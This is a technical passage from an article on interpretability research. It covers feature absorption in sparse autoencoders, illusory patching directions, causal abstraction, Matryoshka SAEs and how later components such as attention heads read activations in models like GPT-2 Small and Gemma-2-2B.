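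Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and broke off partway through a sentence where John gives something to someone. The model had to continue with the name that appeared only once. They used gradient descent to look for a direction that would make the model behave as if the first two names had swapped places. Patching along the direction they found in the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased the preference.

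One direction, in the residual stream after the same layer, passed these checks. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. Without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent. Patching the whole vector gave a reduction of 123.6 per cent. The method can therefore find a real variable, but the size of the effect alone doesn't show whether a variable is real or artificial.

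The misleading pattern was stronger in an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts such as the locations of two landmarks, patching along a single MLP direction could switch the model's answer from the first to the second. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the full MLP activation had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where later computation can't bypass the patched activation, and testing the direction's role not only by its effect on the output.

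SAE latents should be less prone to this problem, because an ordinary SAE isn't trained to find directions with large effects. But a latent's effect may still come from only part of its direction. For example, the "short" latent affected spelling only through its component along the "starts with S" probe. The researchers already knew how to divide the direction from the output weights for the MLP and from a trained probe for "short", rather than from ablation.

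### Several causal accounts of one network

A complete causal account of the computation could replace deletions. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the account, the researcher sets a variable to the value it takes on another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether their outputs still agree. The share of tests in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

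*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this test becomes vacuous if the map can be any function. The paper reports over 80 per cent accuracy with non-linear maps even on randomly initialised models, which have not learned the task. Intuitively, if every input produces a different activation vector, a flexible enough map can attach almost any variable to those vectors, and the researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

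The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. This excludes many artificial accounts, but it doesn't settle the "lion" case. Consider two algorithms for the network that reads $p$ and $c$:

| | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | $P$: starts with L; $C$: lion | $M$: starts with L, except lion; $C$: lion |
| Activation vector | $P\,p + C\,c$ | $M\,p + C\,(p + c)$ |
| "Starts with L" signal | $P$ | $M + C$ |
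| "Lion" signal | $C$ | $C$ |

Both maps are linear, and both algorithms pass every interchange test exactly. For example, if we copy $M = 1$ from "lemon" to "lion", the second algorithm predicts a "starts with L" signal of 2. The activation vector becomes $2p + c$, and the network's readout is 2, as predicted. The first algorithm is simpler because each signal depends on one variable, but that judgment again relies on counting connections.

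*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the general question of whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, that is, whether the evidence can single one out. In the "lion" example, interchange tests can't single out one of these two algorithms, even with the readers specified and the maps restricted.

A second reply is to test behaviour outside the data, where the encoders matter. For an activation $a\,p + b\,c$ with non-negative strengths, the parent-plus-child dictionary always reconstructs exactly. The merged dictionary does so only when $a \geq b$, and otherwise returns $b\,p + b\,c$, which contains too much of $p$. If we give the network $c$ alone, its "starts with L" readout is 0, but the merged reconstruction raises it to 1. The merged dictionary therefore fails the test for this network.

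Now suppose the network's neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}((p - c) \cdot h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot h)$. Replacing $c$ with $p + c$ leaves both values unchanged, and the same holds whenever $b > a$, so the merged dictionary passes. The parent-plus-child dictionary always passes because it reconstructs every one of these inputs exactly, so the test can only rule out the merged dictionary.

The further a test moves from the data, the more likely it is to activate a dormant direction that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. Small variations around real activations are safer but provide less information.

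### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

One can decide in advance which variables matter and check how well an SAE represents and controls them, instead of looking for the network's own units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) do this for the same name task in GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Earlier work had identified three variables that the model's circuit uses: the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

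The supervised dictionary has one vector for every value of each variable. The vector for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. Adding the vectors for a prompt's three values to the overall average approximately reconstructs that prompt's activation.

Three tests then compare SAEs with this dictionary. The first replaces the activations with their reconstructions and checks whether the model can still do the task. The second removes the reconstructed part and checks whether performance falls. The third, which is the most relevant to the choice of units, edits a variable using at most two latents, for example by changing "John" to "Mary". An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it would with the activation from a prompt that contains the new value.

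A fully merged dictionary could pass the editing test trivially. With about 100,000 latents, an SAE could have one for every combination of the two names and their order. Any edit would then take one deletion and one addition, although the dictionary wouldn't separate the three variables at all. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If latent $i$ has value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, its weight is

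$$\frac{(z_i d_i) \cdot (\hat h - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat h - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2},$$

and the weights of all active latents sum to 1. In the "lion" example, where the offset is zero, turning "lion" into a plain L word removes a weight of $\tfrac12$ with the parent-plus-child dictionary and 1 with the merged one. This makes precise the complaint that the merged latent changes more than the user wanted.

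Basic SAEs trained on the name task reconstructed the relevant information well but were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Newer SAEs, especially those that keep a fixed number of latents, came close to the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task. Editing was also much worse in a control with randomly chosen decoder directions that stayed fixed during training, so the trained directions contributed something.

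Not every causal test shows such a difference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. On a benchmark for editing facts, these versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But success at editing is not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's features.

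The supervised approach also depends on the chosen variables. Fitting one vector to each label by least squares gives $p$ and $c$ if the labels are "starts with L" and "lion", but $p$ and $p + c$ if they are "starts with L, except lion" and "lion". Both fits are exact. Subtracting averages, as in the name task, wouldn't work for nested labels. The vector for "lion" would be $0.8p + 0.95c$ and the one for "starts with L" would be $0.8p + 0.2c$, so adding both to the overall average would count $p$ almost twice on "lion". Subtracting averages suits the name task because that task's variables are not nested.

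Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that imposing the variables is a central limitation. Earlier experiments on the circuit support their choice, but nobody has comparable evidence for most parent-child pairs in a language model.

### How to compute an absorption rate

The absorption metric of Chanin and colleagues also imposes variables, here the 26 possible first letters. It turns the observation about "short" into a rate that researchers can compare across SAEs. The calculation has the following steps.

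1. Give the model a few examples of words and their first letters, then a new word. Record the activation vector at the new word's token and train a linear probe for each letter. Use only held-out words for the remaining steps.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent and add another as long as this raises the F1 score of a combined classifier by more than 0.03. If an SAE has separate latents for "l" and "L", both count as main latents, so this kind of splitting doesn't count as absorption.
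3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much deleting each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average score of the other 25. The SAE's reconstruction error is added back throughout, so that inserting the SAE doesn't itself change the model's output.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
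6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The "short" latent easily meets the criteria, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 and an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. In the "lion" example, a perfect probe identifies all L words, which make up 20 per cent of tokens. The merged dictionary misses "lion", which makes up 5 per cent of tokens and therefore a quarter of the L words, so its absorption rate is 25 per cent. The parent-plus-child dictionary has a rate of zero.

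Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but say that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results. They found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The metric probably underestimates absorption. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses the partial absorption described earlier. If a parent latent has a value of 0.01 on "lion" instead of 1, the measured absorption rate is zero, although a user would hardly notice that the latent is active. The metric also misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction.

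The ablation test also can't be used at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, attention has copied the first letter from the word's position to the answer's position by about layer 18. Deleting a latent at the word's position then has little effect, whether or not the SAE has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues therefore apply the test only through layer 17.

They suggest a variant without ablation. If $d_p$ is the probe's direction, latent $i$ supplies the share

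$$\frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot d_p}{h \cdot d_p}$$

of the activation's component along it. A token counts as absorbed if other latents supply enough of this component and the main latents supply little. This variant works at every layer, costs less to compute and can include partial absorption. But it no longer shows that the model uses the component, since a probe can detect information that later layers ignore.

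Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the main latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another letter. In the best SAEs this worked well on average, but results varied widely between tokens, with some edits succeeding completely and others having no effect. Some of the failures could have occurred because the main latent was already inactive on that token, so switching it off changed nothing.

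### Lower absorption without downstream information

The largest reduction in absorption reported here comes from a method that never looks at later layers. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in a fixed order and divide the dictionary into nested parts, like Russian dolls. Each part must reconstruct the activation vector as well as it can without the latents that come after it. For nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the main loss is

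$$\sum_i \lVert h - \hat h_{m_i} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h_{m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ latents.

This favours the parent-plus-child dictionary in the "lion" example. If the first part contains only the parent latent and the second part contains both latents, the second part reconstructs exactly with either dictionary. On "lion", the first part returns $p$ with the parent-plus-child dictionary, leaving a squared error of 1, and returns nothing with the merged dictionary, leaving an error of 2. Since "lion" makes up 5 per cent of tokens, merging adds 0.05 to the average error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, merging reduces the average penalty by $0.05\lambda$, so the parent-plus-child dictionary has the lower total loss whenever $\lambda < 1$. Putting the "lion" latent first instead would leave an even larger error on the other L words.

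Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known tree of features. A standard SAE's parent latents didn't fire when their children were active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree with only small deviations. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 1,000 latents had a general latent for female words that didn't fire on "Lily", because another latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a general latent without such gaps and latents for particular names.

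They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them at an L0 of 40, using the first-letter test from *SAEBench*.

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50 per cent longer to train. Its reconstructions were slightly less accurate, but at higher L0 they preserved the model's predictions about as well as the other SAEs' reconstructions did.

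The evidence on downstream-aware methods is weaker. Karvonen's SAEs did worse on the first-letter test when the output loss was present throughout training. The other measures are indirect. Braun and colleagues compared decoder directions in end-to-end SAEs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the firing of transcoder latents with that of neurons. Neither measure can be converted into an absorption rate, so these results can't be ranked against the 0.49 and 0.05 in the table.

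A low absorption rate also doesn't show that a dictionary is canonical. A Matryoshka SAE receives only activation vectors, so it would learn the same dictionary for a network that reads $p$ and $c$ as for one that reads $p - c$ and $c$. It learns general latents because its training objective favors them. This is useful if one wants a reliable "starts with L" detector, but it isn't evidence that the network has one.

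The same preference can make other features harder to find. In the sparse language model described earlier, Matryoshka training made the transcoder worse at recovering the known neurons. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, some of them much more frequent than others. Matryoshka SAEs, like two of the other three types they tried, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining 71 per cent of the variance. The data had no hierarchy, so this result is not direct evidence about absorption. But as in Plascencia's experiments, the SAEs reconstructed the data well and recovered very few of the true features.

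In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose five criteria for a good set of latents, including that each concept has only one latent and each latent only one concept. They describe these criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on how later layers use the latents in a particular context.

### Searching for absorption through shared effects

The first-letter metric requires a labelled set of tokens for each parent. Such a set is easy to produce for letters but much harder for an abstract feature such as deception. Researchers also can't list every parent in advance. One proposal is to search for absorption using the effects of latents on a later SAE.

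The two merged latents never fire on the same token, but both write $p$, so deleting either one should affect later latents that read $p$. One can search for pairs of latents that never fire together and have similar downstream effects. In the table below, the first dictionary is merged, and the two numbers in brackets are the changes in the second dictionary's parent and child latents.

| Second dictionary | Deleting the parent latent on "lemon" | Deleting the "lion" latent on "lion" | Cosine similarity |
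|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-plus-child | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 0.71 |
| Merged | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

The shared effect is visible if the second dictionary is parent-plus-child, but not if it is merged in the same way as the first. On "lion", a merged second dictionary's parent latent is already inactive, so deleting the first dictionary's "lion" latent can't switch it off. The method therefore needs a second SAE that has not absorbed the same feature. SAEs trained on nearby layers with the same objective may well have absorbed it too, although differences between training runs could mean that some have not.

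Researchers tried the method on Gemma-2-2B with two Gemma Scope SAEs from different layers. They deleted latents in the earlier SAE and recorded the changes in the later one. They then calculated the cosine similarity of these effects for pairs of latents that had not fired together in about a million prompts. If the method worked, pairs with absorption should have formed a separate group with high similarity. No such group appeared, and the researchers found examples that looked like absorption at both ends of the similarity range.

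Some of the pairs had no apparent connection. Others did fire together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, so even a million prompts had not been enough to rule out joint firing. More fundamentally, latents can have similar effects without firing together for reasons other than absorption. Latents for the tokens "Barack" and "Obama", for example, would never fire on the same token but could affect later layers in much the same way.

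This negative result shows that any signal of absorption in downstream effects is too weak to find with this simple search. Downstream effects may still contain information about absorption, because the experiment used only one measure of similarity and two SAEs that may have shared the same gaps.

### An experiment with two sets of readers

One could test whether a downstream-aware criterion follows the network by giving two networks the same activations. The activations would contain many known parent-child feature pairs, along with independent features, in fewer dimensions than features. The strengths of parents and children would vary somewhat, as they probably do in real models. One network would read each parent and child separately. The other would have, for each pair, one neuron that responds to the parent without the child and another that responds to the child.

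A method that uses downstream information correctly should find the parent-plus-child dictionary for the first network and the merged dictionary for the second. Ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs would serve as controls because they receive the same activations in both cases, so any difference between the dictionaries that either type learns for the two networks must come from chance in training. A downstream-aware method that always returned unbroken parents would do well on the absorption metric but fail this test.

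The comparison would have to match L0, dictionary size and training data, because sparser and wider dictionaries absorb more. It should cover a range of L0 values that includes the true L0 of both the merged and the parent-plus-child dictionaries, with several training runs at each value. In the "lion" example, the merged dictionary has an L0 of 0.20 and the parent-plus-child dictionary has an L0 of 0.25, so a limit of 0.20 would force some merging or reconstruction error whatever the network computes.

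One could measure the degree of merging without a threshold by recording how active the parent latent remains on child tokens and how much of the parent's direction the child latent writes. It would also help to check whether the method recovers the independent features. If it misses most of them, as several methods did in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, its treatment of parents and children is hard to interpret.

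According to the earlier calculations, a per-token penalty on connections between two learned dictionaries should favour merging for both networks. A transcoder with Jacobian matching should instead follow each network's computation, at least if the penalty is large enough and the neurons are not themselves in superposition.

Researchers could run a parallel test on Gemma-2-2B by training end-to-end SAEs and Jacobian SAEs at the settings Bussmann and colleagues used, then comparing their absorption rates with 0.49 and 0.05. Transcoders would need a slightly different metric, because they predict the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input. These rates would show which methods give users reliable first-letter latents, but only tests on the artificial networks, where the downstream readers are known, could show whether those latents are also the right ones.

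## When many later components read the same activations

Each artificial network in that test has only one kind of component reading the activations. In a real network like GPT-2 Small, 72 attention heads and about 18,000 neurons can read the vector that enters layer 6, and nothing in training requires them all to use the same directions. If they don't, there may be no single dictionary that the network uses.

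### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Bushnaq makes this argument with an imagined language model. Researchers often assume that each feature is a single number that a reader can approximately recover by taking the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction. They also tend to assume that $h$ is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its number. Bushnaq argues that this second assumption is an additional one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* similarly distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly.

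His model has a thousand features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", which are rarely active. Their directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace, which fifty attribute directions such as "size" and "furriness" also span. An animal is therefore a particular setting of the fifty attributes. If animal $i$ has the value $s_i$ and the direction $f_i$, and attribute $j$ has the value $t_j$ and the direction $g_j$, then

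$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} s_i f_i \qquad \text{and also} \qquad h = \sum_{j=1}^{50} t_j g_j.$$

Some circuits read the animals, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes. One might use "furry" to predict that an animal in the room could be a problem for people with allergies, and another might use "size" for houses or economies. The model uses all 1,050 variables, and a circuit can recover each of them with a dot product. But the two sums above each equal $h$, so a dictionary that contained all 1,050 directions with their full values would return $2h$.

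Suppose "size" and "furriness" are perpendicular unit directions, and "bear" is 0.8 times size plus 0.6 times furriness. On the token "bear", the component that reads the bear direction should receive 1, and the one that reads the size direction should receive 0.8.

| Dictionary | Values on "bear" | Where the bear reader's input comes from | Where the size reader's input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
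| Animals | bear 1 | bear 1 | bear 0.8 |
| Attributes | size 0.8, furriness 0.6 | size 0.64, furriness 0.36 | size 0.8 |
| Both, at half strength | bear 0.5, size 0.4, furriness 0.3 | bear 0.5, size 0.32, furriness 0.18 | bear 0.4, size 0.4 |

Halving every value restores the reconstruction, but the latents no longer have the values that the readers receive. One could instead keep the full values and halve the length of every decoder direction, since a canonical basis does not fix scale. That repairs the values but not the connections, because the bear reader still gets half of its input from the bear latent and half from the attributes.

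### Three tangled graphs

In the full example, these choices give very different numbers of connections per reader.

| Dictionary | Reader of one animal | Reader of one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 |

With the animal dictionary, the circuits that store facts about animals look simple, but a circuit that reads "size" has a thousand connections. With the attribute dictionary, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has fifty connections. Using both dictionaries at half strength makes every circuit complicated.

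The table omits the overlaps between different animals, whose dot products are about $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. The overlap between "elephant" and a typical attribute is no larger. But all fifty attribute latents are active on "elephant", and together they supply the elephant reader's entire input, at about 2 per cent each. The parrot latent is inactive on that token, so its overlap adds nothing to the reader's input.

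Suppose each of the 1,050 variables has one reader. The animal dictionary then needs 51,000 connections, the attribute dictionary 50,050 and the combination 101,050. If every reader could use the dictionary that suits it, 1,050 connections would be enough. So counting connections across the whole graph hardly distinguishes the two pure dictionaries, and both need almost fifty times as many connections as the computation itself.

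A per-token count hides the problem, as it did for merged latents, because only a few animals are active on any one token.

Bushnaq expects such cases to be common, because language models seem to consist of many circuits and there is little reason for those circuits to share a basis. He calls this a guess and has not measured how often it happens. This expectation is why he would first decompose the weights into circuits, then infer the features from what each circuit reads.

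### Is an elephant anything besides its attributes?

Several people discussing the example objected that the model has no real elephant feature. If "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the attributes are the basic units and the animals are just common combinations of them. The model could not represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, or distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same attributes. On this view, a dictionary should learn the attributes, just as it should learn "red" and "triangle" instead of "red triangle".

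Bushnaq accepts that one can call the attributes basic, but replies that certain combinations are still special because circuits respond to them. He adds that a graph drawn in attributes makes those circuits hard even to recognise. Neurons are basic units of the architecture in the same sense, and every feature is some combination of their values, yet few people think this makes a network easy to understand in terms of neurons.

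He also thinks the model can represent more than the objection allows. For a tiny elephant, it can add the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction. The elephant reader still receives about 1, with an error of around 0.14, and the "tiny" reader receives 1 plus whatever an ordinary elephant contributes. A "cute rabbit" therefore comes out slightly cuter than "cute" alone, which Bushnaq doesn't find odd. Only a few such attributes can be added at once, but random feature directions in fifty dimensions have the same limit of roughly $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ active features.

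Another objection is that fine-tuning could add new attributes. Suppose it teaches the model which animals' names score well in Scrabble, and the model stores this as a new attribute. An old circuit for "elephants are afraid of mice" would keep reading the old combination of attributes, while new circuits would read a combination that includes the Scrabble attribute. The old and new circuits would then refer to different "elephants". If the model had a separate elephant direction, they would at least share that direction.

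Bushnaq agrees that interpretability tools should check for this, but he doesn't think it is specific to his example. Fine-tuning can also shift an ordinary elephant direction slightly, perhaps to reduce interference with new features, so that new circuits read the shifted direction while old circuits still read the original. A good tool would report two circuits with related but distinct inputs.

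He then offers a version in which the subspace has a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has its own random label. The objection is stronger here than he allows. A dictionary of the fifty attributes and the thousand labels reconstructs $h$ with every variable at full value, and if the elephant reader uses only the label, it has a single connection. The connections become tangled again only if the reader uses the whole elephant direction, including its attributes.

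A later component has some reason to read the whole elephant direction. If the attributes and the label each make up half of the squared length, interference from other animals is about 10 per cent of the signal for a component that reads the whole direction, and about 14 per cent for one that reads only the label. However, a component that reads only the label doesn't react when the context changes the attributes. Which kind a trained model has is an empirical question. It is the same question as the one about "lion", with the label corresponding to the child's own direction $c$ and the whole elephant direction to $p + c$.

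Another suggestion was to mix the two kinds of unit freely and use the shortest description for each token. An unusually cute rabbit would be "rabbit" plus 0.2 times "cute", which is simpler than a list of fifty attributes or a blend of other animals. But the "cute" latent would then differ from the value that the cuteness reader receives. If an ordinary rabbit has a cuteness of 0.3, the reader receives 0.3 on an ordinary rabbit, where the latent is zero, and 0.5 on the cute one, where the latent is 0.2. This is feature absorption again, with "cute" as the parent.

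### Colour and shape

Later components sometimes all use the same features. In their argument about features of the activations and of the model, Bushnaq and Chughtai describe a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately. As in the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, sparsity favours composed latents such as "blue square" (an L0 of 1) over separate latents for colour and shape (an L0 of 2). Here both dictionaries have four latents, so the preference doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. No later component uses the composed latents.

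Counting connections clearly favours the separate latents here. If there is one reader for each colour and one for each shape, the separate latents need 4 connections in total. The composed latents need 8, because each reader has to connect to two of them. For example, the reader of "blue" has to connect to both "blue square" and "blue circle".

The geometry also prevents a reader from taking out one composed object with a dot product. If each object's vector is the sum of its colour and its shape, then

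$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square}.$$

If a reader's dot product with each of the other three objects is zero, its dot product with "blue square" is also zero. To respond only to "blue square", a neuron therefore needs a threshold, so that blue and square together activate it but neither does alone. Such a neuron reads the direction "blue" plus "square". It has 2 connections to the separate latents and 3 to the composed ones, since "blue circle" and "red square" also change its input.

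One commenter doubted that the composed latents do any harm, since one can find the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The commenter thought that a dictionary is valuable mainly because people can understand it, and that studying a computation at several levels of detail may even help. The authors' side replied that the same defence would apply to the neurons, which represent the activations with no error. A dictionary has not done its main job if one has to consult the later layers to find out which latents belong together.

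Both sides have a point because they have different goals. Using "red square" as a feature loses little if the goal is to learn which concepts a model represents, but it gives the wrong variables for the model's computation.

### Counting a mixed population

With the parent and child features, we can analyze more exactly the case where readers use different directions. The following calculation for the "lion" example is not a published result. Suppose $a$ readers lie along $p$ ("starts with L"), $b$ along $c$ ("lion"), $e$ along $p - c$ ("starts with L, except lion") and $m$ along $p + c$.

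| Readers | Number | Connections each, parent-plus-child | Connections each, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $p$ | $a$ | 1 | 2 |
| Along $c$ | $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Along $p - c$ | $e$ | 2 | 1 |
| Along $p + c$ | $m$ | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | $a + b + 2e + 2m$ | $2a + b + e + 2m$ |

The totals differ by $a - e$, so the parent-plus-child dictionary has fewer connections exactly when $a > e$. For example, with 3 readers along $p$, 10 along $c$, 1 along $p - c$ and 100 along $p + c$, the parent-plus-child dictionary has 215 connections and the merged dictionary has 217. With 1 reader along $p$ and 3 along $p - c$ instead, the parent-plus-child dictionary has 217 and the merged dictionary has 215.

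The hundred readers along $p + c$ make no difference, even though the merged dictionary contains that direction, because they also respond to plain L words. Since $(p + c) \cdot p = 1$, they connect to both merged latents. The merged dictionary gains only from readers whose weights on the parent and the child cancel.

The penalties are again $\mu$ per connection and $\lambda$ per active latent, and the child is active on a share $q$ of tokens. The parent-plus-child dictionary has the lower total penalty when $\mu(a - e) > \lambda q$. If "lion" has ten more readers along $p$ than along $p - c$, this holds when $\mu$ exceeds $0.005\,\lambda$.

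The result also depends on the measure. If one adds up the absolute sizes of the connections, with decoder directions of length one, the merged total exceeds the other by about

$$0.71\,a - 0.29\,b - e + 0.41\,m.$$

Now all four groups matter. With one reader along $p$ and three along $c$, the parent-plus-child dictionary has fewer connections (4 against 5), but the merged dictionary has a smaller sum of connection weights (3.83 against 4).

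The dictionary with the lower total still gives the minority of readers extra connections. With 60 readers along $p$ and 40 along $p - c$, choosing the lower total selects the parent-plus-child dictionary, which makes 40 readers look more complicated than they are. A larger dictionary doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a dictionary spans a space of $n$ dimensions. A reader has a single connection only if it is perpendicular to every latent except one. The other latents then span only $n - 1$ dimensions, so only one reader direction can connect to that latent alone. The latent must also supply a dimension that the others don't, and at most $n$ latents can do that. So the dictionary, whatever its size, gives a single connection to at most $n$ different reader directions.

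The "lion" example has two dimensions, so the readers along $p$, $c$ and $p - c$ cannot all have just one connection each. In Bushnaq's example, at most 50 of the 1,050 reader directions can have just one connection. The rest can seem to have just one only if we ignore small overlaps.

### Tasks that identify their variables

There is also a positive result for the case where later components share a set of variables. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that many sparse tasks can identify the variables behind them up to order and scale, which is all a canonical basis requires.

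Suppose a function turns each input $x$ into a list $z(x)$ of $m$ true variables. Each task $t$ has labels that depend on $W_t\, z(x)$, where $W_t$ is a matrix of weights with only a few non-zero columns, so the task uses only a few of the variables. A researcher sees the inputs and the labels but not $z$. The researcher trains one encoder $\hat z(x)$ for all tasks together with a separate linear predictor for each. Suppose the predictors fit every task perfectly, and none of them uses more variables than the true $W_t$ does. Then

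$$\hat z(x) = D P\, z(x),$$

where $P$ only reorders the variables and $D$ only rescales them.

Mixing the variables makes the tasks less sparse. If the encoder learns $\hat z = Lz$ for some invertible matrix $L$, the predictors become $W_t L^{-1}$, and a task that needed one true variable may need several mixed ones. For example, a task that uses the parent feature "starts with L" needs one variable if the encoder supplies "starts with L" and "lion", but two if it supplies "starts with L, except lion" and "lion".

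The theorem supposes that there are infinitely many tasks and that the encoder is continuous. It also needs the following conditions.

- Different values of $W_t\, z(x)$ give different distributions of labels.
- Some $m$ inputs have linearly independent lists of variables.
- The tasks supply $m$ linearly independent rows of weights.
- Among tasks that use the same variables, the weights vary so freely that no fixed combination of them has a positive probability of being exactly zero.
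- For every variable, the tasks that don't use it between them use all the others.

Like the softmax, the first three conditions determine the representation only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix. Adding sparsity and the last two conditions restricts that matrix to reordering and rescaling the coordinates.

The variables do not have to be statistically independent, so a nested parent and child feature still meet the condition on inputs. An L word other than "lion" has the values (1, 0) and "lion" has (1, 1), which are linearly independent. The condition on which variables the tasks use requires that some readers use only the parent and others only the child.

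The condition on varied weights excludes the readers that cause the problem in the count above. If a fixed share of readers lies exactly along $p - c$, their weights on the parent and the child sum to zero with positive probability. When weights vary freely, this practically never happens, so $e$ is zero and any reader along $p$ is enough to favour the parent-plus-child dictionary. The same theorem also applies to a network whose readers lie along $p - c$ and $c$, with freely varying mixtures of the two, but there "starts with L, except lion" is a true variable. Whether the theorem supports an unbroken parent therefore depends on the readers. It gives no answer for a network with large groups of readers along all three of $p$, $c$ and $p - c$.

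Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on artificial images of simple three-dimensional shapes, where the true variables are known. They gave each task a random sparse set of weights. Because the exact method is intractable, they used an L1-type penalty on the predictors. For suitable strengths of the penalty, the learned variables corresponded closely to the true ones, even when those were strongly correlated. A baseline that assumes independent variables did much worse under strong correlation. A suitable strength is hard to choose, because mixed and unmixed variables can predict held-out labels equally well.

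The dictionaries of interpretability research fall outside this theorem because they are overcomplete, with more latents than dimensions. Let $D_{\text{dec}}$ be the matrix of decoder directions, so that $h = D_{\text{dec}}\, z$. A reader with weights $r$ then computes

$$r^\top h = (D_{\text{dec}}^\top r)^\top z.$$

A component that reads $h$ through a vector $r$ has weights $D_{\text{dec}}^\top r$ on the latents. If $h$ has $n$ dimensions, these rows of weights span at most $n$ dimensions, however many components read $h$, so there cannot be $m$ independent rows when $m$ is greater than $n$. Bushnaq's example has at most 50 independent rows, but the theorem requires 1,050. The example also violates the condition on inputs. The attribute values follow from the animal values, so the lists of values for all 1,050 variables span at most 1,000 dimensions.

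An SAE is trained to find latents that are rarely active, while the method of Lachapelle and colleagues allows dense variables and looks for readers that each use few of them. An overcomplete version would presumably have to combine sparse activation with sparse use by readers, and it would require knowing how sparse the readers are.

### What attention heads read

Attention heads show most directly how real readers differ, because each can read only a small part of $h$. A head decides how much attention a token with the activation vector $x$ pays to an earlier token with the vector $y$ by computing a score proportional to $x^\top \Omega\, y$. The matrix $\Omega$ combines the head's query weights, which apply to $x$, with its key weights, which apply to $y$. Singular value decomposition splits it into

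$$\Omega = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_i$, and the strength $\sigma_i$ says how much each pair contributes. In GPT-2 Small a head has at most 64 such pairs in a stream of 768 dimensions, so its scores ignore at least 704 dimensions on each side.

Some signals between heads occupy far fewer dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied the task with two names, in which GPT-2 Small has to avoid the repeated name. Certain "inhibition" heads reduce a later "mover" head's attention to that name. The researchers measured how strongly one head's output weights feed into another's input weights. With whole matrices, the measure was mostly noise, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. When the researchers split the matrices into singular components, individual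 components stood out, including one from an inhibition head that scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

Deleting one such component usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent. Scaling one up or down switched the head's attention between the names. The signal therefore carries a position (first or second name), not the name itself. Patching the inhibition components between similar prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference and changed its answer in 35 per cent of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for this purpose changed the answer in 45.1 per cent.

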